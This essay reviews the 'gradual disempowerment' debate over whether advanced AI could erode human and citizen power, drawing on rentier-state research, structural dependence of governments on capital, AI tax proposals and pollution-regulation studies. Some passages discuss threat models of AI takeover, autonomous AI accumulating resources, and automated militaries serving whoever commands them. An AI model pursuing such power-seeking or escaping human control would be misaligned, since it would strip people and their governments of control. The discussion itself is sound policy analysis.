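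Defenders of the state can go further and argue that AI may make formal power more effective. At present a minister's order passes through many officials, any of whom can delay or quietly ignore it. An AI system that followed the law would leave less room for that, so whatever voters managed to enact would be carried out.

The points above answer the concern about companies, but Kulveit's argument is about the state, which has needed people to supply, among other things, the force behind taxation. A general who plans a coup today has to recruit many officers, any of whom may inform on him. An automated army would report a plot only if its designers had built it to. Obedient machines would make an elected government more effective, but they would do the same for a general or a president who refused to leave office. Safeguards therefore have to specify whose orders the machines will accept,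 and they have to be in place before the machines are deployed.

Pensioners are also weaker evidence than they look. They vote alongside workers who have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves, and the state still needs those workers. Nobody has seen an electorate in which hardly anyone is economically useful. One participant on the paper's side of the debate suggested that what happens to the old will happen to everybody, since their influence fades once they leave work and lose touch with the places where people make decisions. The size of pension budgets suggests otherwise, at least for influence over public spending.

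### How much Davidson's reply defends

The most detailed reply was Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he described as very rough notes after a couple of days with the paper. Davidson works on the risk that AI helps a small group seize power. His main claim was that the persuasive versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI, meaning systems that do not pursue what the people in charge of them want, or end with power concentrated in a few people. He saw little reason to think that well-aligned AI would disempower everyone, and guessed that this was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

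Davidson gives several reasons. Even when labour is worthless, some humans will own the companies and the machines, and AI can invest on their behalf. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. Because a few countries and a few companies lead the field, only dozens of people would have to agree to stop a ruinous race. They would meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and truthful AI advisers would warn them of what was coming. Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of America and China would let themselves be sidelined under those conditions.

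Zvi Mowshowitz takes nearly the opposite view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thinks people would hand power to AI step by step even if each system faithfully served its user and developer, and that humanity would probably not survive the result for long.

Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post. (Copies of the thread without names don't label the comment, but a later contributor answers a follow-up question "on Jan's behalf".) He thought he and Davidson were using the word alignment differently, and believed the argument still holds if alignment means that AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts tolerably. He also asked whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the president personally, a republic would be turning into a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would resist. If it served the state as an institution, the humans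 at the top would gradually be reduced to signing things. In his view, the heads of large organisations already serve those organisations more than they control them.

Davidson answered that a system faithful to the state should pursue the state's formal goals, which include protecting its people, and that leaders who saw themselves losing control could change its instructions. The paper's defenders replied that leaders might accept a bargain that was good for them for a century and bad for everyone later. Short-sighted people could make such a bargain without any technical failure, and it puts pressure on others to accept the same terms. The defenders also doubted that rivals would cooperate easily, since there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperation.

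Much of this dispute concerns whether presidents and chief executives would lose power along with everyone else, which hardly matters for collective goal-setting. If a few dozen people decide what profit-seeking achieves, the public no longer sets goals through market rules, however secure those few dozen feel. Davidson, the paper's best-known critic, wrote that he basically accepted its arguments about the state, except that he thought those who formally control the government would keep their power. He agreed that a state which no longer needs its citizens' labour loses a reason to serve them. His criticism therefore doesn't dispute the paper's most serious challenge to setting collective goals through market rules.

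He did propose a way to give people incomes of their own instead of yearly handouts. The state would use taxes on AI to give everyone a one-time sum, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. His opponents replied that property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, and that people who lose their savings may starve if they can't work. They added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

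Alaska has tried something close to this with oil. The state repealed its personal income tax in 1980, put part of its oil royalties into a permanent fund, and has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Jay Hammond, the governor at the time, hoped that people with a stake in the fund would defend it, and they have done so loudly in election after election. But in 2016 a later governor vetoed about half of the money set aside for the dividend, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature must approve the payment each year. Although Alaskans had a popular and well-established right to the money, its size was still a political decision. Individual accounts of the kind Davidson described would be harder for a government to take money from than a common fund, though it could tax them too.

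### Kings who kept the title

Davidson's argument assumes that formal power will remain real power, and Kulveit offered a counterexample. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs and descends from officials who began collecting customs for the king around the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say over the duties and could spend the revenue, but the king today has neither power. Kulveit suggests that people could similarly keep an income collected in their name but have very little say over how it is raised or used.

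Another contributor to the thread, also unnamed in the copies, objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. His younger son, James II, tried again and lost the throne. The American colonies rebelled over taxes, and the French executed Louis XVI. On this account, British kings gave up their remaining power peacefully only after these events, because they had seen what could happen if they resisted. If AI followed the same pattern, AI systems would take some countries by violence and others would then surrender. That is the familiar fear of an AI takeover rather than a gradual loss of power.

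The historical record partly supports each of them. By 1689, violence had settled who would win a direct fight between the English Crown and Parliament. The Crown then kept losing power for a century and a half without any rising in Britain to force it. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse a bill, in 1708. In 1834 William IV dismissed a government he disliked, but the voters and the Commons brought it back within months, and no British monarch has since dismissed a government against the wishes of the Commons. Fear of revolution may have sped up the Crown's loss of power after 1789, but it can't explain the loss in the decades before.

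The kings usually had to face their parliaments because they needed money, a point neither side said much about. Charles I governed without Parliament for eleven years, until he had to summon one to pay for a war with the Scots. Louis XVI called the Estates-General in 1789 because his treasury was close to bankruptcy. The bloodiest cases in the objection therefore support Tilly's history. A king who could have taxed a handful of AI-run firms would not have needed to summon a parliament.

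The king's income makes Kulveit's example more worrying. When George III came to the throne in 1760, he handed the revenue from the Crown's lands to Parliament in exchange for a fixed yearly payment. The bargain was sensible at the time, but it left him dependent on an allowance that Parliament voted, and before the decade was out he had to ask Parliament to clear his debts. Citizens who swapped wages for a state dividend would be making a similar exchange, with less bargaining power than he had.

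The analogy fails in one important respect, because a king was one person who needed the cooperation of a political class, whereas voters are nearly the whole population and choose the government directly. Also, when kings lost power, other people gained it. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, pointed out that the industrial revolution reduced the aristocracy's influence and that few people now regret it. He asked whether a peaceful decline of human power might also be good from an impartial point of view. It might be, but a public that could no longer choose its goals would still have lost the rule-making channel, even if it liked the results.

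### Oil money and accountable government

Oil states offer many more cases than kings do, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as their existing example of governments that can do without their citizens. A rentier state gets most of its money from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its people. The economists Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in the 1980s, mainly to explain the Arab oil monarchies. They argued, roughly, that a government that does not tax its people faces little pressure to give them a say.

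The political scientist Michael Ross tested this statistically in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and examined whether dependence on oil exports predicted the score five years later, controlling for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's earlier level of democracy. Greater dependence on oil was associated with less democracy, both within and outside the Middle East, and the effect was larger in poor countries than in rich ones.

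Ross also tested explanations and found tentative support for three. Oil governments tax little and spend freely, which reduces demands for a vote. They can afford large security forces. And oil brings wealth without moving people into the industrial and service jobs where workers in other countries have organised. AI could plausibly have any of these effects.

In a later paper, *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), Ross tested the slogan itself on the same range of countries and years. Higher taxes relative to the services people got in return made countries more democratic, but higher taxes as a share of national income did not. This suggests that people demand a say when they feel they are getting a bad deal from the government. It also casts doubt on the hope that generous payments funded by AI would keep citizens politically active, since a government that gives people money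 and doesn't tax them is offering them a very good deal.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged Ross's method of comparing countries with one another in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides its oil, and some lasting feature of a country, such as a weak state, might cause both dictatorship and reliance on oil. A government that drives away every other industry, for example, will depend on oil because nothing else is left. Haber and Menaldo therefore built datasets that reach back to the nineteenth century for some countries, and tested whether a country became less democratic as its oil income grew, compared with its own past and with neighbours that had no such income. They found no such link, and in many of their tests oil went with slightly more democracy.

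Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) with Haber and Menaldo's own data. Until the 1970s, they argued, foreign companies pumped most of the oil in poorer countries and took much of the profit. Then governments nationalised the industry, and the money began to reach rulers. In the data since then, oil-rich dictatorships have been less likely to become democracies. Looking at the whole century would hide this effect, because for most of it rulers mostly did not receive the money.

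That reply is persuasive on timing, though it leaves a shorter period to study and so less certainty about cause. The evidence also bears mainly on dictatorships, where oil seems to help rulers stay in power. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross did not find that oil brought down rich democracies. Norway struck oil in 1969, after 85 years of governments that answered to parliament, and has one of the most accountable governments in the world. The fear about AI concerns existing democracies, and for them the studies of oil are less alarming than the paper's brief reference to rentier states suggests.

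A field experiment by Laura Paler in Indonesia, published in 2013, comes closer to testing the mechanism. She led some citizens to think of their district's budget as coming from their own taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. Those in the tax group were more willing to monitor the budget and to act against the officials in power. The experiment covered only one district and the intervention was brief, but random assignment rules out the objection that Haber and Menaldo made to Ross.

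### How an AI-funded state would differ

Oilfields cannot move, but an AI firm can shift its data centres, and even more easily its reported profits, to a country that taxes it less. A government that relies on AI taxes would therefore have to please the firms as well as tax them, a form of what political scientists call structural dependence. Gulf monarchs do not rely on taxes from their citizens and, since nationalisation, have been largely free of the oil companies' influence too. A government funded by AI taxes might also escape its citizens' influence, but come under that of a few firms.

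Who owns the AI firms matters as much. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and a country that only uses their systems is like an oil producer before the 1970s, with the profits going abroad. It would lose tax revenue from wages and gain little in return. Its government would be poor and would still depend on taxing whatever its citizens had left. The comparison with a rentier state fits the few countries that host the firms and tax them successfully.

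The comparison with oil understates the problem in other ways. No government in Ross's data could do without human labour. Even the richest oil states need teachers, builders and guards, although several Gulf states hire foreigners for much of this work and so need less from their own citizens. On the other hand, oil money is easy to hide inside a state company, while taxes on listed companies appear in published accounts. Citizens who can see the sums can at least argue about them, as Alaskans do.

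Writers who accept much of the disempowerment argument mostly look to institutions for protection. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho calls competition policy a critical tool, presumably because a government facing many AI firms is in a better position than one facing two, and he also wants political institutions to change. An interview with the researcher Rose Hadshar, summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, supports stronger checks and balances and better public understanding of what is going on. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* draws on earlier research for the idea of a "protective belt" of organised civil society, the rule of law and established political parties.

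These suggestions are sensible, but they depend on people taking part. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, another essay that builds on the paper, notes that unions and similar bodies have turned into services whose members pay a monthly fee and seldom attend. It predicts that people will become less involved the more a central authority does for them. Homann asked citizens to take part in politics out of conviction. A society that lived on state payments would depend more on that conviction while giving people fewer occasions to practise it.

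Davidson suggested leaving much of the problem until it appears, because a gradual change gives people time to study it and better AI to help them respond. But the warning signs may arrive late. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise while AI takes over part of the work and collapse only shortly before it can do everything. Voters would see little reason to worry while wages were rising, which is also when the government would still need them.

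## Economic models of governments that depend on investment

In a market economy, jobs and tax revenue depend on private investment, which a government cannot order anyone to make. According to the claim of structural dependence, even elected governments must therefore favour the owners of capital. If this were always true, a society could impose only the rules on its firms that investors would tolerate. Simple economic models suggest that the constraint is real, but that its strength depends greatly on which tax a government uses and whether investors expect it.

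### Reforms that punish themselves

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known version of the claim in his book *Politics and Markets* (1977) and his 1982 essay "The Market as Prison" (reprinted in Ferguson and Rogers, *The Political Economy*). He argued that the cleverest way to design a society that resisted change would be to make any attempt at reform trigger a punishment automatically, and he thought markets already worked this way. If a legislature raises business taxes or makes firms clean up their waste, the firms expect lower profits, invest less and hire fewer people. Voters then blame the government for the slump, and officials lose their jobs instead of the executives who cut investment.

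This can happen without anyone conspiring or lobbying. A manager who hears that new regulations are coming and shelves an expansion is only being prudent. Lindblom traced the effect to the fact that market societies can command officials but have to induce business people, so any change that business people dislike weakens the inducement. Other groups can protest too, but a strike takes organising and usually hurts fewer people. In Lindblom's own town, fumes from a chemical plant smelled bad and irritated people's eyes, but the town and the state both hesitated to act because the plant might move to another state.

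According to a 1978 review of the book in The New York Review of Books, Lindblom also described businesses using their power more deliberately. They won subsidies, tariffs and tax rebates by threatening to perform poorly, and they put far more money into politics than anyone else. Campaign-finance laws could in principle limit that money, but the automatic punishment would remain because it comes from ordinary business decisions.

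Lindblom claimed less than his prison metaphor suggests. He wrote that change is "repressed, not wholly stopped", and that business people often exaggerate the harm a reform will do. For example, he thought the carmaker Chrysler was almost certainly wrong to blame its financial troubles largely on environmental rules.

Lindblom proposed that the state buy off the business veto. Defence contractors accept close government control in return for assured profits, and he suggested offering a similar bargain to firms in ordinary markets. McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, compared this idea with the record of the American defence industry. He agreed that the Pentagon can control its contractors and noted that it keeps a "parallel hierarchy" of officials to follow their costs and decisions, but he argued that many contractors submit because they have no other customer. When the Atomic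 Energy Commission offered firms assured profits to build experimental nuclear plants, with little control attached, only a few accepted, and without much enthusiasm. McNaugher concluded that Lindblom's scheme was feasible but would probably be very expensive, since firms with other customers would charge a great deal to give up their independence.

He also pointed out that American firms already had to follow environmental, drug and workplace safety rules, and that their customers paid for these through higher prices. This is a useful correction to Lindblom, since it suggests that the punishment is worst when a cost falls on only some competitors, such as those in one state.

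### A tax that leaves investment alone

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested the logic of the claim with a formal model and concluded that it is false in a static sense. With the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment. The tax has to fall on profit that owners take out of the firm for themselves and exempt profit that they reinvest.

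Suppose a firm has made €1 of profit. The owner can take it out now, or invest it at a 10% return and have €1.10 next year. With a 40% tax on profit taken out, the owner can have €0.60 now or €0.66 next year, which is still a return of 10%. The tax makes the owner poorer without making investment less attractive, because it takes the same share of both options. If the owner invests, the government acts like a silent partner, giving up €0.40 this year and collecting €0.44 the next. Under an ordinary 40% tax on all profit, with no relief for reinvestment, the owner would have €0.60 left to invest, earn €0.06 on it and pay tax on that too, so the return would fall from 10% to 6%. Lindblom's argument applies to this kind of tax.

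It also applies to the better-designed tax before it takes effect, as the third row of this table shows.

| Tax on profit taken out | Owner takes the money now | Owner invests and takes it next year | Return on investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €1.00 | €1.10 | 10% |
| 40% in both years | €0.60 | €0.66 | 10% |
| 40%, expected to start next year | €1.00 | €0.66 | −34% |
| 40% now, with repeal expected next year | €0.60 | €1.10 | 83% |

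If owners expect the tax but can still avoid it, they stop investing and take out what they can. Even a small or uncertain tax can have this effect. A rate of just over 9% would wipe out the whole return, and a one-in-four chance of a 40% tax would reduce the average result of investing to €0.99. This helps explain Lindblom's remark that merely debating a reform can damage the economy, even though the reform would do no damage once passed. The last row shows the opposite problem. Owners who expect a repeal leave their profits in the firm, so the tax raises almost nothing in the meantime.

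Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore found that the state may depend on capital in a dynamic sense, with governments free in the long run but constrained while a reform is pending. How much this constraint matters in practice depends on how long the reform is pending and how soon owners want their money. An owner who planned to leave the €1 in the firm for ten years would still earn about 4.5% a year after paying the new tax.

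A government can shorten the wait by making a tax take effect on announcement, as Britain often does with tobacco duty. But a party that wants to tax capital heavily usually has to campaign for it, and a legislature has to debate it. The losses from anticipation therefore come with the open procedure that makes a tax a collective choice. A government that avoided them by passing its tax overnight would give investors reason to fear the next surprise. *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel 2024) describes the same dilemma. A tax today cannot change how much people have already saved, which seems to justify taking nearly everything, but people are still deciding how much more to save.

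The freedom the model promises also depends on strong assumptions. Investors must believe that the rate will stay at 40%, although every election gives them a reason to doubt it. Tax officials must be able to tell real investment from disguised private spending, such as a company yacht. The government must share losses as well as gains, for instance by giving relief to a new firm that invests before it has any profit to tax.

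### Capital that can leave

By the 1990s most rich countries that had restricted the movement of capital across their borders, among them Japan, France, Italy and Sweden, had relaxed their controls. Most had also cut their top tax rates on companies and personal incomes, and a common explanation was that capital would otherwise leave. Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, found this explanation unconvincing. The same example illustrates their reasoning. With a stable 40% tax, an owner who takes out the €1 has €0.60 left. Invested abroad at 10%, it becomes €0.66, the same as the owner would have had by keeping the money at home. But if the tax is expected and not yet in force, the owner can take out the full €1, invest it abroad and have €1.10 next year instead of €0.66. This gives even an owner who doesn't want to spend the money this year a reason to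 take it out, whereas with closed borders that owner would have kept it at home. Wallerstein and Przeworski concluded that mobile capital constrains governments more only when investors expect taxes to rise.

Their conclusion holds for governments that use the right tax. Many countries instead tax profits earned in their territory and give only partial relief for investment, which lowers the return on new projects there. Such taxes lead to tax competition, in which governments lower taxes to attract or keep mobile capital.

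Suppose capital in a small country earns a return of 20 − 0.1*k* per cent, where *k* is the capital invested in billions of euros. The return falls as capital arrives because workers and good sites become scarcer. Investors can earn 10% abroad, so they keep investing until the return at home falls to 10%, which happens at €100 billion. The country then taxes the return by *t* percentage points. Capital shrinks until 20 − 0.1*k* − *t* equals 10, which leaves 100 − 10*t* billion euros. Revenue is *t* per cent of that amount, or *t* − 0.1*t*² billion euros, and it is highest when *t* is 5.

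| Tax, in percentage points | Capital if one country acts alone | Its revenue | Revenue per country if all levy the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €80 billion | €1.6 billion | €2 billion |
| 5 | €50 billion | €2.5 billion | €5 billion |
| 8 | €20 billion | €1.6 billion | €8 billion |

The last column assumes that the world's total capital is fixed. Since no country offers a higher return than another, each keeps its €100 billion, and under the 8-point tax owners have to accept a 2% return. A return that low would probably discourage some saving, so the true figure would be less than €8 billion.

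The lone country loses more from the tax than it collects. Without the tax, its €100 billion of capital produced €15 billion a year, of which investors received €10 billion and local workers and landowners €5 billion. At the 5-point tax, which raises the most money, the local share falls to €1.25 billion. With the €2.5 billion of revenue, the country has €3.75 billion, down from €5 billion. In this model any tax would leave a lone country worse off, which is why economists who study small open economies so often recommend a tax of zero on mobile capital. *Vanishing Tax on Capital Income in the Open Economy* sets out conditions under which the best tax on capital income is zero. But the paper also treats the return on existing capital as a rent, meaning income beyond what it takes to bring an investment about, and notes that a government could tax this away without loss of efficiency.

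Agreements among countries are hard to keep for a related reason. Suppose every country levies 8 points and one drops its tax altogether. Owners elsewhere earn 2%, so capital flows in until the country has €180 billion of it and the return there has also fallen to 2%. The country gives up €8 billion of revenue, but its workers and landowners gain €11.2 billion. A government that cared only about its revenue would have stayed in the agreement. Concern for jobs and wages tempts governments to leave, as Lindblom would have expected. An enforceable floor, such as the global minimum tax on large multinational companies, is meant to remove part of that temptation.

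Models with other assumptions reach different results. *Capital Taxation May Survive in Open Economies* (Braulke and Corneo, 2003) shows that even when capital moves perfectly freely, under plausible circumstances some country always gains by introducing a tax on capital invested within its borders. The tax lowers the world's income but also redistributes it. A country could gain, for example, if it is large enough for its tax to push down returns everywhere, so that it pays less to foreign investors. *Residence- and source-based capital taxation in open economies with infinitely-lived consumers* (Gross, Klein and Makris, 2020) models governments that can tax both capital located in the country and residents' capital anywhere. Countries that differed only in size and productivity then chose exactly the same taxes as they would have with closed borders. Those taxes eventually fell to zero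 in both cases, so competition was not the cause. Taxing residents' capital abroad requires officials to find out what residents own there, and a country that cannot do that is back in the situation shown in the table.

### A tax base that shrinks with wages

Governments have so far taxed capital by choice, but AI may leave them with little else to tax. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* estimates that labour receives 50–70% of national income worldwide, and that labour taxes provide nearly half of government revenue in developed countries. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the maximum revenue from taxing wages, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. If workers receive 60% of income, a 40% tax on wages raises 24% of output. If they receive 10%, even a 100% tax could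 raise no more than 10% of output, and it would raise less in practice because few people would work without pay.

The tax system may speed the change. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an employer who replaces a worker with software stops paying payroll tax on that worker's wage. In many countries payroll taxes fund pensions and health care, which the displaced worker may need sooner than expected.

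Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying on consumption taxes during a period when machines do most of the work but people still do the consuming. In their model, a constant 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. The consumption tax reaches owners of capital when they spend. Because its rate is constant, it doesn't discourage saving, just as a stable tax on profit taken out of a firm doesn't discourage investment. Both taxes have the same weakness, which is that the state may be unable to commit to a constant rate. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, his essay with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell warns that rich people may then move their spending into years when the consumption tax is low.

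Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which autonomous AI systems accumulate resources for purposes that involve no human consumption. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax the systems' capital directly. They compare this to a fishery deciding how many fish to catch and how many to leave to breed. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4%. People who cared more about the future would set a lower rate. The calculation assumes that humans can still collect the tax, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt this.

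The model's main results also depend on tax rates never changing and on capital being unable to move abroad, since the model has only one economy. The proof that everyone can gain from replacing a tax on capital income with a higher consumption tax requires two more assumptions, that people's relative earning power stays fixed and that nobody has trouble borrowing.

Trammell and Patel also expect wages to lose their importance, but they want a steeply progressive tax on capital itself. They concede that it would be less efficient than today's capital taxes, because saving would drive growth directly in a fully automated economy, but they accept this to limit inequality and keep ownership widely spread. They also think redistribution could become easier in one way, as long as democracy lasts, since the state would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to make them work hard. In his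 reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht separately addresses their claim that labour's share of income will go to zero and their claim that a global tax on capital would then be nearly the only remedy. The separation is useful because the first claim is an assumption about technology. Trammell and Patel themselves cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour in the United States. If people remain a bottleneck in some important kind of work, labour's share could even rise, and governments would keep most of their present tax base.

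### Machines that stay and services that travel

A data centre is expensive to move once built, so a government can tax an existing one much as it can tax any past investment. But the chips go out of date within a few years, and the company may put the next ones somewhere else. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the old equipment where it is and sends all new investment to the other country. The low-tax country ends up with twice as much capital as the high-tax one after around a decade if the return is 5% a year, and after only a year if the return is 100%.

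They add that automation would remove the main reason capital has to stay near people. Factories now need skilled workers, but a robot factory could go almost anywhere. In the tax-competition model, the return would then fall much more slowly as capital arrived. Suppose the return were 12 − 0.02*k* per cent instead of 20 − 0.1*k*. The country would still attract €100 billion without a tax, but its revenue would peak at a tax of 1 point, which would raise €0.5 billion instead of €2.5 billion.

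Data centres still need land, electricity and grid connections, and places with plenty of these can charge for them. Taxes on land and natural resources have the advantage that owners cannot move land abroad. However, Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources currently earn no more than about 5% of world income, which limits what a tax on them could raise. They think the share may stay low for a long time. Countries with cheap power may therefore raise useful revenue this way, but probably not enough to replace taxes on wages.

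AI services are more mobile than the machines that run them. A model in one country can serve customers in another, so a country that taxes its own data centres may end up importing the same services. Customers are much less likely to move. If a government taxes AI services where people buy them, domestic and foreign suppliers face the same tax and gain nothing by moving their computers. A single country can therefore use such a tax without driving capital away. Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already collect tax on digital services through the seller at checkout.

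### Proposals to tax AI

Faivre and Cen list several AI taxes that American politicians have begun to propose. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax, in their own shares, into a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund for workers and infrastructure, financed by technology companies. Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first American tax directly on the electricity that data centres use.

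Firms can avoid each measure of AI activity in a different way. In the table below, a token is a small chunk of text that a language model processes at a time.

| What the state taxes | How firms could avoid it or pass it on | How the two papers assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or other AI services sold to users | Run a model of their own | Korinek and Lockwood favour it for final consumers; Faivre and Cen note that it misses the training of models |
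| Computing time that firms rent | Build their own data centre | Korinek and Lockwood would mostly wait until AI systems accumulate resources for themselves |
| Electricity and water at data centres | Move to another state or country, or charge customers more | Faivre and Cen value its wide coverage but warn of relocation |
| Profits above a normal level | Report the profits elsewhere | Both see a case for taxing rents; Korinek and Lockwood stress that rents are hard to tell from a reward for risk |

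The two papers disagree about taxing businesses that buy AI services. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt them, because a tax on what firms use in production makes investment less attractive. Faivre and Cen discuss taxing these purchases, because companies use the services to replace workers. A government that wants to raise revenue with the least harm to investment should follow Korinek and Lockwood, while one that wants to slow job losses should consider the tax. Korinek and Lockwood accept that a tax on labour-replacing technology can steer inventors towards tools that help workers, but they say this stops working once human labour has lost most of its value.

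Sanders's tax on existing shares comes close to the efficient tax on past investment, because owners cannot undo what they have already built. But a young company that expects to become large enough to owe the tax has a reason to grow more slowly or move abroad while the bill is pending. Korinek and Lockwood think that fears of expropriation make one-off levies on capital impractical, and they suggest that governments instead use tax revenue to buy stakes in AI companies. The state would then share in the gains if AI transformed the economy and would lose little if it did not. Legislating quickly would also reduce the damage done while a bill is pending. This is easier for tax bills, because the US Congress can pass major fiscal legislation by a simple majority, while most other bills need a larger one in the Senate.

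Even a quick law has to define AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether a company that adapts someone else's model is a developer, and expect firms to relabel their products or split themselves up to stay outside any definition. They consider taxing any firm that advertises AI as an AI firm. They also warn that these companies have the money and expertise to shape the tax in their favour, and that some harms, such as discrimination, should not have a price, since firms might treat payment as permission.

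The largest sums would probably depend on agreement among countries, which is why Windfall Trust has proposed a progressive global corporate tax. Trammell and Patel think such agreements are becoming more necessary and harder to enforce. Other governments can pressure a tax haven today because its economy is small. If growth came from capital alone, the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and could then threaten anyone who tried to punish it. Trammell and Patel have only a "tenuous hope" that AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

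## Statistical studies of regulation and international competition

Trammell and Patel simplify by assuming an investor who sends every new machine to whichever country taxes it less. Real firms have customers, trained staff and buildings they are still paying for. Only records of past behaviour can show how much these keep firms from moving, and whether rules redirect profit-seeking at all. Economists have studied both questions most closely through industrial pollution and corporate tax, because governments have kept good records of them for decades.

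### American factories, 1990 to 2008

Between 1990 and 2008, American manufacturers cut their emissions of the most common air pollutants by about 60% while producing considerably more. Tighter laws and regulations may have caused the drop. But dirty production may also have moved to China and Mexico, or factories may have become more efficient and burned less fuel for each tonne of steel. Only the first explanation would count as evidence for the rule-making channel.

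Shapiro and Walker (2015), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, matched the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory of emissions to Census Bureau records of what each plant made, sorted into 1,440 products. They then calculated how emissions would have changed if making each product had stayed as polluting as in 1990. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which come from burning fuel and help to form smog, would have risen by 20 to 30%, but they fell by almost half. The mix of clean and dirty products hardly changed, so nearly all of the fall came from making the same goods with less pollution. This counts against the theory that America moved its dirty industries abroad.

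To find out why firms had become cleaner, Shapiro and Walker built a model in which firms decide how much to spend on cutting pollution, enter and leave the market, and trade internationally. Because the United States mostly regulates air pollution through hundreds of overlapping standards and permit schemes rather than a tax, they calculated the tax per tonne that would have led firms to behave as they did. This implied tax roughly doubled for nitrogen oxides and rose by 100% to 250% for most of the regulated pollutants.

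They then reran the model over the same period several times, letting one influence follow its real path while holding the others at their 1990 levels. When only foreign competition changed, emissions of nitrogen oxides in 2008 were about 5% below the 1990 level. When only American productivity changed, they were about the same as in 1990. When only regulation changed, the model reproduced most of the actual fall in emissions.

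A weakness of the method is that Shapiro and Walker never observe how strict the rules are. In their model the implied tax is proportional to an industry's sales divided by its emissions, so if an industry halves its emissions without losing sales, its implied tax doubles, whatever the reason. If engineers everywhere had happened to discover a cleaner burner, the resulting drop in emissions would have looked like the effect of stricter rules.

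Two checks make this less worrying. In 2003 a cap-and-trade programme for nitrogen oxides began to cover power stations and large industrial plants in the eastern United States. The implied tax on the affected industries rose by about 230% relative to other industries and regions, and the rise began only when the programme started. The second check used carbon dioxide, which American law left almost unregulated during these years, and its implied tax fell by about 4%. A general improvement in fuel efficiency would have cut carbon dioxide too, since the same fuels produce it. Better filters would not have cut carbon dioxide, so this check cannot rule out improvements in filters, but firms have little reason to buy filters that no rule requires.

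Foreign competition mattered so little partly because China's exports were not concentrated in dirty industries and partly because imports supplied less than a tenth of what Americans bought. Shapiro and Walker's estimates also imply that pollution accounts for only about 1% of production costs in the average industry, and few firms would move a factory overseas to save part of that. The finding should therefore hold for other rules that cost firms little, but it doesn't show how firms would respond to a rule that takes a fifth of their income.

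### Carbon permits in France

The European Union's carbon market allows a more direct comparison because it covers some firms but not other, similar firms. A factory that burns fuel for heat or power has to take part if its equipment has a capacity of 20 megawatts or more. A firm with a 25-megawatt plant and a 5-megawatt plant is therefore covered, while a firm with two 15-megawatt plants is not, although both can burn the same amount of fuel.

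Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, used this feature to study French manufacturers from 1996 to 2012. They had official records of fuel use, output, jobs and imports for 4,201 firms, 252 of them in the carbon market. They paired 149 of the 252 with similar unregulated firms in the same industry and compared how the firms in each pair had changed since 2000, just before the plan became public. Emissions in the two groups moved together until trading began in 2005, and then the regulated firms' emissions dropped.

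The table gives their estimates of how regulated firms changed relative to the firms they were paired with. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Outcome | 2005–2007 | 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions | −14% (−25 to −3) | −16% (−31 to −2) |
| Emissions per euro of value added | −10% (−23 to +3) | −17% (−32 to −3) |
| Value added | −5% (−22 to +12) | +10% (−6 to +25) |
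| Jobs | 0% (−7 to +7) | +5% (−5 to +14) |
| Capital stock | +8% (−1 to +17) | +11% (−1 to +22) |

Colmer and colleagues calculate that the market accounted for between 28% and 47% of the fall in French industrial emissions over these years. They accurately describe the effect on output and jobs as undetectable, but this does not show that the rule cost nothing, since the estimated range includes a loss of a fifth of value added in the early years.

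Emissions might also have moved elsewhere. A firm could close its furnace and buy the same parts from a supplier in Turkey, which would cut its own emissions without reducing the total. Colmer and colleagues estimate that regulated firms' imports rose by 4.5% in the later period, which could easily be chance. They found that even the largest rise consistent with the data, 18.6%, could explain at most a tenth of the fall in emissions per euro of value added. The firms also did not buy more electricity from the grid or switch to gas. They spent more on cleaner production equipment, such as efficient boilers. In interviews from 2009, managers of firms in the market were more likely than other managers to say that they had improved their use of process heat.

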